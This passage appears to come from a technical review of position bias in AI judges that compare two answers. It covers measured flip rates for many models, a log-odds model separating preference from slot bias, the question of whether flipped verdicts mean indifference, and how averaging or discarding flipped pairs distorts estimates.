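| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

With the article first, almost all of DeepSeek's flips favoured the first summary. With the article last, most favoured the second. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, though GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one percentage point when the article came last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, because it favoured the second slot in both layouts. A position term estimated with one prompt layout may therefore have the wrong sign for another, so a developer who moves the source text needs to measure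 it again. Neither layout was consistently better, since putting the article first lowered the flip rate for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but raised it from 33% to 53% for DeepSeek.

The effect of how close the answers are in quality is harder to establish. Shi and colleagues report that judges are much more consistent when the quality gap is large, which fits the log-odds model. But they measured quality by the judges' own win rates and counted every flip as half a win for each side. A judge that flipped on every pair would give both models a win rate of 50%, making the gap zero however different the answers were. Part of the relationship they found therefore comes from how they measured quality.

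*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* compared flipped and consistent pairs using similarity measures that don't depend on the verdicts, and found almost no difference. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868. A comparison of the summaries' sentence structure gave 0.375 and 0.371. These results are weaker evidence against an effect of closeness than they seem, because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of each other, which left little variation to detect. Similar summaries can also differ in quality, as when two match almost word for word but one gets a key number wrong. The paper's explanation, which the next section examines, is that judges fall back on position when they can't easily see a difference in quality.

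### Newer judges

Position bias persists in more recent models. Lech Mazur (2026) launched a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model changed its choice when the order was swapped on 45% of the pairs that counted as decisive. GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 66%, which is more than noise alone can explain. The versions are nearly equal in quality by design, so these rates are probably much higher than the same judges would show on answers of clearly different quality.

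Order can also reverse the result of a whole comparison. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human version won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. If we ignore ties and treat all the comparisons as alike, this gives a b of about 0.8 towards the first slot and a Δ of about 0.6 in favour of the AI versions. Separate runs in the same order agreed on 83–87% of pairs. To compare the judge with people, the paper always showed it the human video first and took a majority vote over three runs, which reduces noise but not position bias.

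The three judges in *BayesJudge* favor the second slot instead, as their position terms showed. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot in both orders on 795 pairs, choosing the second on 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot both times on 273 pairs and the first on 27. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers containing advertisements. The judges failed the swap test on 31% of judgments on average, and the best judge failed on 24%. They failed more often when the advertising was unlabeled (34%) than when it was labeled (29%). These figures are not directly comparable with forced-choice flip rates because the judges could declare ties, and a change from a tie to a win also counted as a failure.

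*The Format is the Filter* gives the clearest comparison of three small or low-cost models from the past year. Each judge compared 500 candidate answers with a reference answer to the same question, in both orders. The table gives each judge's average preference for the candidate answer (q) and its slot bias (b, positive towards the first slot), on the +2 to −2 scale described earlier. The reference was usually better than average, so q should be negative. The last column comes from a separate test in which each judge compared the reference with an exact copy 4,000 times.

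| Judge | Preference q | Slot bias b | Declared identical answers tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −0.07 | +0.89 | 42.3% |

The two tests gave similar results for Nemotron. Its average verdict on identical answers was 0.92 towards the first slot, close to its b of 0.89. Its preferences between different answers also had little to do with quality, correlating at only 0.10 with the gap between the scores GPT-4 gave them. The correlations for DeepSeek and Qwen were 0.44 and 0.37.

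DeepSeek and Qwen almost always recognised a tie between identical answers, but when the answers differed, both tended to favour the second one. A developer who tested them only on identical answers would have concluded they had almost no position bias. Identical texts are easy to recognise, so they are a poor substitute for two different answers of equal quality.

These biases affected which answers a judge would pick as training data. The researchers also ran a tournament in which each judge compared every pair of answers to a question once, always seeing the earlier-listed answer first. On questions with four answers, DeepSeek chose the last-listed answer as the winner 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron chose the first-listed one 67.5% of the time. If position had no effect, each figure would have been about 25%.

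None of the models named here was released in the second half of 2026, so the strongest current judges could have higher or lower rates.

Running every comparison in both orders doubles the number of runs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested a way to avoid some of them. In four judges, a simple classifier used the model's internal activations from a single run to predict which pairs would flip if the order changed, and it did better than a baseline without the activations. That could let developers reserve the second run for risky pairs, but it doesn't show what causes the flips. The activations might reflect a bias towards one position, or only that the answers are close, in which case noise would cause more flips too.

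### Order effects when there is only one answer

A judge that grades answers one at a time may still show position bias, by favouring a score because of where it appears in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open-weight judges for this bias. It rotated the scores in a five-point rubric so that each appeared in every position equally often. A judge without position bias would therefore choose each position 20% of the time.

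On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last-listed score 31.4% of the time and the first-listed one 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the two about equally often. All three models received the same prompts, so the differences in direction come from the models. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. On a set of stories, GPT-OSS-20B's bias fell sharply between the low and medium reasoning settings, then rose slightly at the high setting.

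When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion differed by 0.80 points on a five-point scale depending on its position in the list.

These shifts can change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt, first by their scores with the rubric's scores listed in the usual order, then by their average scores over all rotations of that order. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had the least position bias overall, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. This can happen even when the average bias is near zero, because individual scores can still move up or down with the order,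 and a small change can reverse the ranking of two answers with similar scores.

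## Does a verdict that flips with the order mean the judge is indifferent?

One idea is that judges fall back on position when they can't easily see a difference in quality. A stronger version treats a flip as a sign of indifference. On this view, a judge that picks the same slot in both orders has no preference between the answers, and picks one only because the format doesn't allow a tie.

The difference matters whenever someone counts an order flip as half a win for each answer. That even split is accurate if the judge is indifferent, but it discards the judge's preference if there was one and position outweighed it. Most of the evidence below points to outweighed preferences, although judges' behaviour on identical options fits the indifference view better.

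### The case for indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the fullest case for indifference. To test whether language models have consistent preferences about the world, they wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, showed every pair in both orders and pooled the choices. They then fitted a Thurstone model to estimate a utility for each outcome.

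These choices have no correct answer, but they use the same format as pairwise judging and have the same problem. On some pairs, a model picked the same label, "A" or "B", in both orders.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model without a preference, when it has to choose, could answer at random or always give the same response, such as "A". Averaging over the two orders turns either pattern into an even split, which is how a utility model represents indifference.

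In the clearest example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It took the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000, and the money in both when the sum was $10,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so it took whichever option came first. Its choices therefore followed the amount of money sensibly, and it repeated "A" only at the middle sum, where the two options were presumably close in value.

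They also compared utility models fitted with and without averaging over the two orders. Across a wide range of language models, the utility models fitted with averaging predicted held-out choices markedly more accurately. They call this strong evidence that the language models use position to express neutrality.

Two other observations fit this explanation. In a random sample of pairs on which the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B", as if each had a default answer. Larger models, which had firmer preferences overall, showed fewer order effects.

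In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun some of the experiments suggested estimating the effect of position alongside the utilities instead of averaging it away. The estimate would show how many dollars or lives a favoured slot is worth in a model's choices. One of the authors replied that order effects are how models represent indifference in a forced choice, much as a person who doesn't care might always pick "A". The critic then sketched a version that gives every outcome two utilities, one for each slot, but warned that a model may favour different slots on different questions. The critic ultimately doubted their own proposal and found the argument about indifference sensible.

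The proposal deserved more confidence, because it amounts to estimating the position term b. In the critic's own example, GPT-4o-mini had to choose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. It chose the money 68% of the time when the money came second, and the person 99.999% of the time when the person came second. In log-odds, these figures give a Δ of 5.4 in favour of saving the person and a position term of 6.1 towards the second slot. The preference is very strong, but the position effect is slightly stronger, so the second option was the likelier choice both times, which looks like indifference.

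The first of those percentages is unreliable. With the same prompt, the author got over 95% for saving the person, and the critic's repeats ranged from about 60% for the money to about 90% for the person. But each of these values implies a Δ above 5 when combined with the critic's figure for the other order.

### A constant position term predicts the same results

Suppose a judge in the log-odds model is deterministic, so it always gives the likelier verdict, and b favours the first slot. When its preferred answer comes first, the judge picks it because Δ + b is positive. When that answer comes second, its log-odds are Δ − b, so the judge picks it only if Δ is larger than b. If Δ is smaller, the judge picks the first slot again and the verdict flips. The same holds for a bias towards the second slot, so a deterministic judge's verdict flips whenever |Δ| is smaller than |b|.

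This rule reproduces GPT-4o's choices without any indifference if the judge values the car at $4,000, b is 0.8, and Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the money to the car's value.

| Money offered | Δ for the money | Log-odds of money, shown first | Log-odds of money, shown second | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −1.39 | −0.59 | −2.19 | Car in both orders |
| $3,000 | −0.29 | +0.51 | −1.09 | First option in both orders |
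| $10,000 | +0.92 | +1.72 | +0.12 | Money in both orders |

This judge prefers the car to $3,000, but the preference is too weak to overcome the first slot's advantage.

The same judge would flip at every sum from about $1,800 to $8,900. It can't be indifferent between the car and all of those sums, because it prefers more money to less. Mazeika and colleagues define indifference as equal utility, and only one sum can have the same utility as the car. They also describe the $3,000 case more loosely, as a lack of strong opinion. That description is compatible with a position term, but it doesn't justify recording the preference as zero.

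Averaging should also improve the fit whether or not the judge is indifferent. Suppose a deterministic judge has a Δ of 0.3 and a b of 1. With the position effect removed, it would pick its preferred answer 57% of the time. Using a single order gives either 100% or 0%, while averaging both orders gives 50%, which is much closer to 57%. The utility model has no term for position, so it fits the averaged data better even though the judge has a preference. A fairer test would compare averaging with a utility model that includes a position term, but Mazeika and colleagues compared it only with not averaging.

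A constant b also explains why each model leaned in one direction, and why models with firmer preferences flipped less often.

Treating flips as indifference is a much larger error for some judges than for others, because the strength of preference a flip can hide depends on the size of b, which differed widely between the three judges in *BayesJudge*. If each judge always gave its more likely verdict, a flip by DeepSeek-V4-Flash could hide only a very weak preference, where the preferred answer would win 53% of the time without position bias. The limit would be 64% for GPT-4o-mini and 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

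A judge whose verdict flips with the order may still prefer one answer. To find out, a researcher needs to check whether swapping the answers changes how often the judge picks the first slot. If b is 2, a judge with no preference would pick the first slot 88% of the time in either order. A judge with a Δ of 1 would pick it 95% of the time when its preferred answer was there and 73% of the time when the other answer was. Both judges usually pick the first slot, so a single verdict in each order would usually not distinguish them. Repeated sampling in each order would reveal the difference, as would the probabilities the model assigns to each verdict.

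### Undecided human observers

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) presents a formal model of an observer who sometimes can't decide. The model places two boundaries, instead of one criterion, on the difference in evidence between two presentations. The observer answers "first" if the first presentation is ahead by more than the upper boundary, and "second" if the difference is below the lower boundary. Between the boundaries, the observer is undecided and has to guess in a forced choice.

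They argue that standard theory is inconsistent without this middle region. In the usual model of tasks where people say whether two stimuli are the same or different, small differences look like no difference. But in the usual model of tasks where people say which stimulus is stronger, they can always tell, even though researchers often instruct them to guess when they see no difference.

An observer can be undecided even when one presentation is stronger than the other, because the undecided region can be wide. In one of the paper's illustrations, the boundaries lie 1.5 units above and below zero, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise in a single presentation. An observer with these boundaries would be undecided on 71% of trials when the two presentations were equally strong, and on 60% when one was stronger by one unit.

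An observer who always answers "first" when undecided says "first" whenever the difference is above the lower boundary. An observer who is never undecided, but has a single criterion at that boundary, makes the same choice on every pair, so no number of forced choices can tell the two apart. Always answering "first" when undecided is therefore another description of a shifted criterion, and under either description the evidence can favour one option on a pair that flips.

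Observers who guess "first" only some of the time produce a differently shaped curve, but García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that the guessing bias still mixes the sensory and decisional parts of a choice. To fix this, they propose letting people report that they are undecided. A later section discusses this option for AI judges.

Another approach is to change the question. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, showed people a striped pattern tilted slightly from the horizontal and asked whether it pointed up or down towards an imagined reference point. The reference was sometimes on the right and sometimes on the left. Moving it reversed the correct key for a given tilt but left the pattern unchanged. If a person saw the pattern as slightly rotated, they misjudged its tilt in the same direction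 each time, so their preferred key switched when the reference moved. If they favoured the "up" key when unsure, they did so wherever the reference was.

Of 32 participants, 30 showed a sensory bias and 15 showed a decisional one. In the first of the two experiments, the sensory biases were about three times as large as the decisional ones. The decisional biases were consistent with a shifted criterion.

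A researcher could run a similar reversal on AI judges by asking which of two answers is worse, as well as which is better. A model that uses "A" as a placeholder should answer "A" to both questions. A model that evaluates the first answer more favourably should answer "A" when asked for the better one and "B" when asked for the worse one. The test would show whether position affects the model's evaluation of the answers or only its choice of response. It would not separate a placeholder from a shifted criterion, since both predict the same answers.

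### Preferences that appear at a higher temperature

*Fragile Preferences* looked for preferences behind order flips by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, a model almost always gives its most probable response, however narrow the lead. At temperature 1, it draws each response with the probability it assigned to it. The paper uses the two settings to define three kinds of preference:

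| Preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1, both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | Same slot in both orders | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Same slot in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

An invented example in the paper illustrates a fragile preference. Option a has a utility of 5, option b has a utility of 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins, because 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5, so the verdicts hide the preference for b. With random noise spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first option's utility, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the comparisons.

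The researchers then tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs of paint colours for a child's room. Each model compared one pair in each of four quality tiers, for twelve combinations of model and tier. At temperature 0, the models picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in every combination. At temperature 1, they showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve. Twelve tests at the 5% level would produce less than one false positive on average, and three of the results had p-values below one in a million.

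The other four combinations might be cases of indifference or of preferences too weak to detect, because the method can reject indifference but can't prove it. Each colour pair had 100 choices at temperature 1, so a colour had to be chosen at least 61 times to reach significance on an ordinary two-sided test.

It is also unclear how often consistent flipping hides a preference. The researchers chose options of similar quality and kept pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so the 12 out of 12 result at temperature 0 is unsurprising. This selection doesn't explain the eight preferences, because it made preferences harder to find. The résumé comparisons gave similar results, and in one case a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

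Raising the temperature can reveal a preference but can't create one. It divides all the log-odds by the same number, which brings probabilities closer to one half but can't change which option Δ favours. If the model gave "first" the same probability whatever the content, the pooled choices would split evenly at any temperature.

The direction of the bias changes between quality tiers, which is evidence against both simple accounts. With the colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option in the top two tiers and the second in the bottom two. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first only in the top tier, and Llama 3 8B favoured it in all but the lowest. A single learned placeholder would always be the same slot, and a constant b would always have the same sign. The paper suggests that models may compare each option with an implicit standard, which would exaggerate good options and penalise bad ones,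 but it didn't test this explanation. It also proposes using the direction of the bias as a clue to quality, so that a strong preference for the first slot would hint that both options are good.

All three models date from 2024, as do the newest models in *Utility Engineering*, so neither paper shows how current judges behave.

### Position and preference measured directly

For models with public weights, researchers can measure preferences without repeated sampling. A language model gives every next word or symbol a raw score, called a logit. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B" at temperature 1. One run in each order therefore gives Δ and b for that pair.

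Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with seven open-weight models that chose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. In the easiest pairs, one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. In the trade-off pairs, the portfolio with the higher return also had more risk. In the equal-utility pairs, both portfolios had the same value under a utility formula fitted to the models' choices.

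| Type of pair | Pairs that flipped | Average size of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% | 6.1 |
| Trade-off | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal utility | 42% | 1.8 |

Flips became more common as preferences weakened, but the average preference was still substantial on the equal-utility pairs. Without position bias, a model with a Δ of 1.8 would choose one portfolio 86% of the time. The utility formula is an approximation, so a model could still prefer one of two portfolios with equal utility under the formula.

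The average of 1.8 also includes the 58% of equal-utility pairs that did not flip. Preferences on the flipped pairs were probably weaker, since a flip requires |Δ| to be smaller than |b|. The study shows that position gradually decides more of the verdicts as Δ shrinks, but it doesn't measure how strong the preferences were on the flipped pairs alone.

A rise in flips on harder pairs doesn't show which of the two views is right. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino gave five models Italian questions with two possible answers. Position bias was nearly absent when the prompt included a passage containing the right answer, and it grew steeply as the researchers removed the passage and then replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. A model that picks by position when it is indifferent would behave this way, and so would a model with a constant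 position term and a shrinking Δ.

Buchanan and Foster's data contain a result that a constant b can't explain. They also showed each model two identical portfolios and published an index of how evenly it split its choices between them. From this index we can calculate the minimum average size of the position effect in log-odds. The next table compares that minimum with the average position term on pairs of different portfolios, where a positive term means a bias toward the first slot.

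| Model | Position term, different portfolios | Size of position effect, identical portfolios | Flips, equal-utility pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +1.38 | at least 7.7 | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.30 | at least 4.9 | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | over 10 | 36% |
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.38 | at least 3.1 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.72 | at least 0.4 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | at least 0.3 | 38% |
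| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.59 | at least 1.9 | 59% |

For several models, position had a far larger effect when the options were identical. We would expect this if a model recognised that the options were the same and fell back on a default response. Part of the gap could arise because opposite biases cancel in the first column but not in the second. Cancellation is unlikely to explain the gap for Qwen 3 14B, which favoured the first slot across the whole range of returns and risks tested.

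So the indifference view may well be right about options that a model recognises as equal. But the much smaller position terms on different portfolios suggest that models treat identical options differently from merely close ones. Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, but the flip rates in their appendix contradict this.

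A small position term doesn't guarantee few flips. Llama 3.1 8B had a small position term, but its preferences were also weak. One extra unit of fitted utility moved its log-odds by only 0.04, compared with about 1.5 for Gemma 4 31B, yet the two models flipped on similar shares of the equal-utility pairs.

The position term also varied with the portfolios being compared. For Qwen 3 8B, it was +0.30 on a set of pairs chosen for statistical efficiency and about −1 on randomly drawn pairs. An estimate of b from one set of comparisons may therefore have the wrong sign for another, even with the same prompt.

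When four of the models reasoned before answering, the position term became larger in all four, and for Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.17 to 2.63. The models also responded more strongly to utility, but in every case this response grew by a smaller factor than the position term. If the models relied on position only when they lacked a preference, stronger preferences should have reduced its effect.

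### Are flipped verdicts right half the time because the judge is guessing?

Comparing verdicts with trusted labels seems to offer another test. *Will the Judge Flip?* did this for four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges. When a judge's verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, its verdict in the original order matched the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs. When the verdict flipped, the original-order verdict matched on only 47–51%.

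Accuracy near 50% on the pairs that flipped doesn't show that the judges were guessing. When a verdict flips, the judge picks a different winner in each order, so it is right in exactly one of them. The accuracies in the two orders must therefore add up to 100% on these pairs, as noted in a footnote to the paper. If the better answer comes first about half the time, each accuracy will be near 50% whether or not the judge has a hidden preference.

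Suppose a judge picks the first slot on every flipped pair. Its accuracy on those pairs is the share in which the better answer came first. That figure depends only on how someone ordered the answers, so it provides no evidence about the judge's preferences.

A better test would be to calculate Δ for each flipped pair from the log-odds in both orders, then check how often Δ favours the reference answer. If it did so half the time, the hidden preferences would be useless for finding the better answer, even if they were real. If it did so 60% of the time, counting each flip as a tie would discard useful information.

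The flips in this study can't come from the judges alternating randomly between the answers, which rules out one form of indifference for these judges. They were set to give their most probable response at each step, and repeating the original order on 100 pairs changed none of the verdicts. Swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge.

The results also cast doubt on a constant position term. If b were the same for every pair, the log-odds in one order would nearly settle whether the verdict flips. With a b of 1, a judge would flip exactly when its log-odds for the first answer were between 0 and 2. When the researchers tried to predict flips from these log-odds, they rated a flipping pair as more likely to flip than a non-flipping one from 52% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B to 74% for Qwen3-8B, where 50% is chance. A constant b should have allowed much better predictions.

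The judges in this study wrote a brief explanation before each verdict, which may account for the poor predictions. A judge might begin by praising whichever answer it read first, then give a confident verdict that fits what it has written. Its log-odds would then be far from zero in both orders, even though the winner changed. The position effect would arise partly during the reasoning and differ from pair to pair, so a single value of b would describe it poorly.

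## Which estimators work when each pair is judged in both orders?

Suppose a judge mildly prefers answer X to answer Y but strongly favours whichever answer comes first, with Δ = 1 and b = 4 in the log-odds model. It picks X 99.3% of the time when X comes first (log-odds of 5) and 4.7% of the time when X comes second (log-odds of −3). Without the position bias, it would pick X 73.1% of the time. A b of 4 is extreme, but it makes the differences between procedures easy to see.

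The table shows what each common procedure would report about this pair after a very large number of independent verdicts.

| Procedure | X's share of wins | Log-odds for X |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 99.3% | 5.00 |
| X always second | 4.7% | −3.00 |
| Random order | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| Both orders, flips counted as ties | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| Both orders, flips discarded | 88.1% | 2.00 |
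| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Position term fitted | 73.1% | 1.00 |

With a fixed order, the result depends almost entirely on which answer came first. The three procedures that produce 52% give the same estimate in the long run. If the judge sees the pair once in each order, X wins both times in 4.7% of cases, Y wins both times in 0.6%, and the verdict flips in the other 94.7%. Counting each flip as half a win gives X 52%, the average of 99.3% and 4.7%. Random order is the noisiest of the three because X may, by chance, come first more often than second. Using each order equally often makes the variance of the estimated share almost ten times smaller here.

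The 52% figure correctly predicts how often this judge will name X when the order is random. But it is a poor measure of how much the judge prefers X, because it is so close to the 50% expected from a judge with no preference.

Averaging probabilities always picks the same winner as averaging log-odds, because a response's average probability of winning across the two orders is above one half exactly when its two log-odds add up to more than zero. A developer who needs only the winner of each pair can therefore use either method, provided the judge's probabilities are available. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared averaging the probabilities with combining the two verdicts alone, which gives a tie when the verdicts disagree. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote an explanation before choosing, averaging raised its accuracy on the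 RewardBench benchmark from 68.9% to 74.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 88.6%.

Written reasoning makes these probabilities less useful, because a model often puts nearly all the probability on one verdict once it has argued for it. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. The log-odds after reasoning are very large, and they may depend on which argument the model happened to write. For a judge that reasons first, it is safer to sample many complete responses in each order, as *Fragile Preferences* did at temperature 1, and count the verdicts.

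If the example judge is run 100 times with X first, there is about a 50% chance that it picks X every time, which makes the log-odds computed from the counts infinite. The log-linear correction gives a finite but noisy value. Even in large samples, an equally precise estimate of Δ takes about 17 times as many verdicts from this judge as from an unbiased one, or about eight times as many if the researcher already knows b from other pairs.

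### How much averaging shrinks a preference

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculated how much averaging over the two orders weakens a preference. Let D be the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second when two answers are equally good. In the log-odds model, D = tanh(b/2). For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging the probabilities from the two orders multiplies the log-odds by 1 − D².

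| Position term b | First slot chosen, equal answers | Log-odds left after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% |
| 4 | 98% | 7% |

Averaging the two orders does little harm when a judge's position bias is weak. With the position terms from *BayesJudge*, averaging would preserve nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's log-odds and 92% of GPT-4o-mini's, but only 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

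This unevenness matters when someone compares or combines judges. Some ranking methods give each judge a sensitivity, a number that multiplies the difference between two models' scores, so more sensitive judges influence the ranking more. *Who can we trust?* (2026) averages each judge's probabilities over the two orders before fitting its ranking models. After that step, a judge with a strong position bias looks insensitive even if it separates good answers from bad ones well.

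Liu and colleagues tested the formula on published judgments. They estimated each judge's position term on one set of questions, then estimated its sensitivity on other questions, with and without that term. For the 15 judges with usable ratios, the observed shrinkage closely matched 1 − D² (correlation 0.99 on a log scale). When they averaged matched orders instead, the median judge kept 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

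Adding a position term also reduced the error in predicting unseen AI verdicts by 14–23% across four datasets. Much of that gain may come from predicting which slot a biased judge will pick. Human votes are a better test of the scores, and the error in predicting them fell by only about 1.5%. On MT-Bench, claude-v1 ranked first among six models without the term, but GPT-4 ranked first with it, as it did in the human votes.

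### A locked judge looks neutral

Averaging is especially misleading when researchers use it to measure how firm a model's preferences are. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two values such as candour and care. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with "A" or "B", with the options' letters swapped in half of the runs. A common index measures how far such choices are from an even split. It is 0 if the model splits evenly on every dilemma and 1 if it always picks the same option within each dilemma. Researchers often read a low value as a lack of firm views.

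Won and colleagues count a dilemma as position-locked if the model's most common letter stays the same after the swap. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs under each lettering, so it chose each option exactly half the time. The index gives this the same score as a considered even split. A judge with a preference can also produce such a lock. The example judge, with its Δ of 1, would pick the first slot in all 20 runs under each order about a third of the time. Fitting a position term to a perfect lock doesn't help, because the estimated log-odds are infinite in both orders and Δ could be almost anything smaller than b.

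The three models with the lowest index also had the most locked dilemmas. Won and colleagues then retested the same models, first directly through the provider's programming interface (API) and then with reasoning enabled. The table shows the share of locked dilemmas, with the index in brackets.

| Model | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (0.34) | 39% (0.66) | 22% (0.64) |
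| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% (0.48) | 28% (0.79) | 17% (0.67) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% (0.06) | not available | 22% (0.63) |

For the two Claude models, the entire rise in the index came from changing the client while reasoning stayed off. Turning on reasoning reduced the locks further but did not raise the index. Opus reasoned in only 18% of its runs at the highest effort setting, so the last column isn't a clean test of reasoning's effect.

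Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986 with the index. Won and colleagues warn that this is largely structural. A locked dilemma has a pooled split near 50%, so it adds almost nothing to the index, and nearly any set of models would show a strong negative correlation. They also calculate that an indifferent model answering at random would seem locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. The counts for DeepSeek (18) and Opus (11) are clearly higher than that, but Sonnet's (9) is not clearly higher. The three or four locks that remained with reasoning enabled are too few to establish a position habit.

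They conclude only that a low index can't be interpreted until the researcher has checked for locks, so researchers should report the share of locked items beside it. They don't treat the reasoning-enabled choices as the models' true values, and they did not test all nine models under matched conditions.

Averaging can also create a false difference between judges. In a 2025 study of "AI–AI bias", Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between a description written by a person and one written by a model, in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the results to test whether models prefer their own writing. In the 27 runs that recorded which slot the judge chose, order decided from 8% to 84% of the items. Removing those items changed the AI text's share of wins by 14.5 percentage points on average and 42.4 at most.

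Llama 3.1 70B, for example, chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, almost 20 points less often than the other judges chose them. This gap seems to come from order effects rather than a bias against its own text. Llama's choice changed with the order on 72% of items, compared with 26% for the other judges. On the items where order made no difference, Llama chose its own text slightly more often than the other judges chose it.

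### What is left after discarding flips

Removing the items that order decides is the same as discarding flips. To see what this does, let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, and p₂ the probability when X comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, X wins both with probability p₁p₂ and Y wins both with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Among the pairs that remain, the odds in favour of X are therefore

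[p₁/(1 − p₁)] × [p₂/(1 − p₂)] = e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ)

The position term b cancels, so the log-odds are 2Δ. In the example, X wins 88.1% of the remaining pairs instead of 73.1%, which exaggerates the preference. Halving the log-odds recovers Δ exactly.

Dropping the flips leaves only 5.3% of pairs in this case, but it loses little precision because the flips contain almost no information about Δ when b is unknown. Halving the log-odds of the remaining pairs gives a standard error only about 2% larger than averaging the log-odds from all the verdicts.

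The flips contain information about b because, among them, the odds that the judge picked the first slot both times rather than the second slot both times are e^(2b), whatever Δ is. Liu and colleagues used this relationship to estimate their position terms from matched swaps.

The published figures for Llama's product descriptions imply that Llama chose its own text on about 96% of the items that order didn't decide. If the items were all alike and the verdicts independent, the halving rule would put its share with position removed at about 84%, well above the averaged 63% but well below 96%. Żatuchin recommends recording the position of every choice and modelling its effect rather than removing items.

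The rule fails for a deterministic judge because its two verdicts are not independent draws. Its verdict changes with the order whenever b outweighs Δ, so the example pair would leave no data.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) discards a pair from its ranking unless the same model wins in both orders, and reports the discarded pairs separately as comparisons the judge cannot resolve. Reporting them is useful, but ranking on only the remaining pairs gives log-odds that are too large unless halved. The paper treats the two verdicts on a pair as one observation, since counting them separately would double the apparent sample size.

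Discarding flips removes more data for some judges than for others. The four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* each compared 1,200 pairs, and discarding flips would leave between about 560 and 910 per judge. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, so only about a fifth would remain.

### Pairs of different difficulty

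So far, we have assumed that every pair is equally hard to judge. Real tests mix close calls with easy ones, which causes a new kind of error in several of these procedures.

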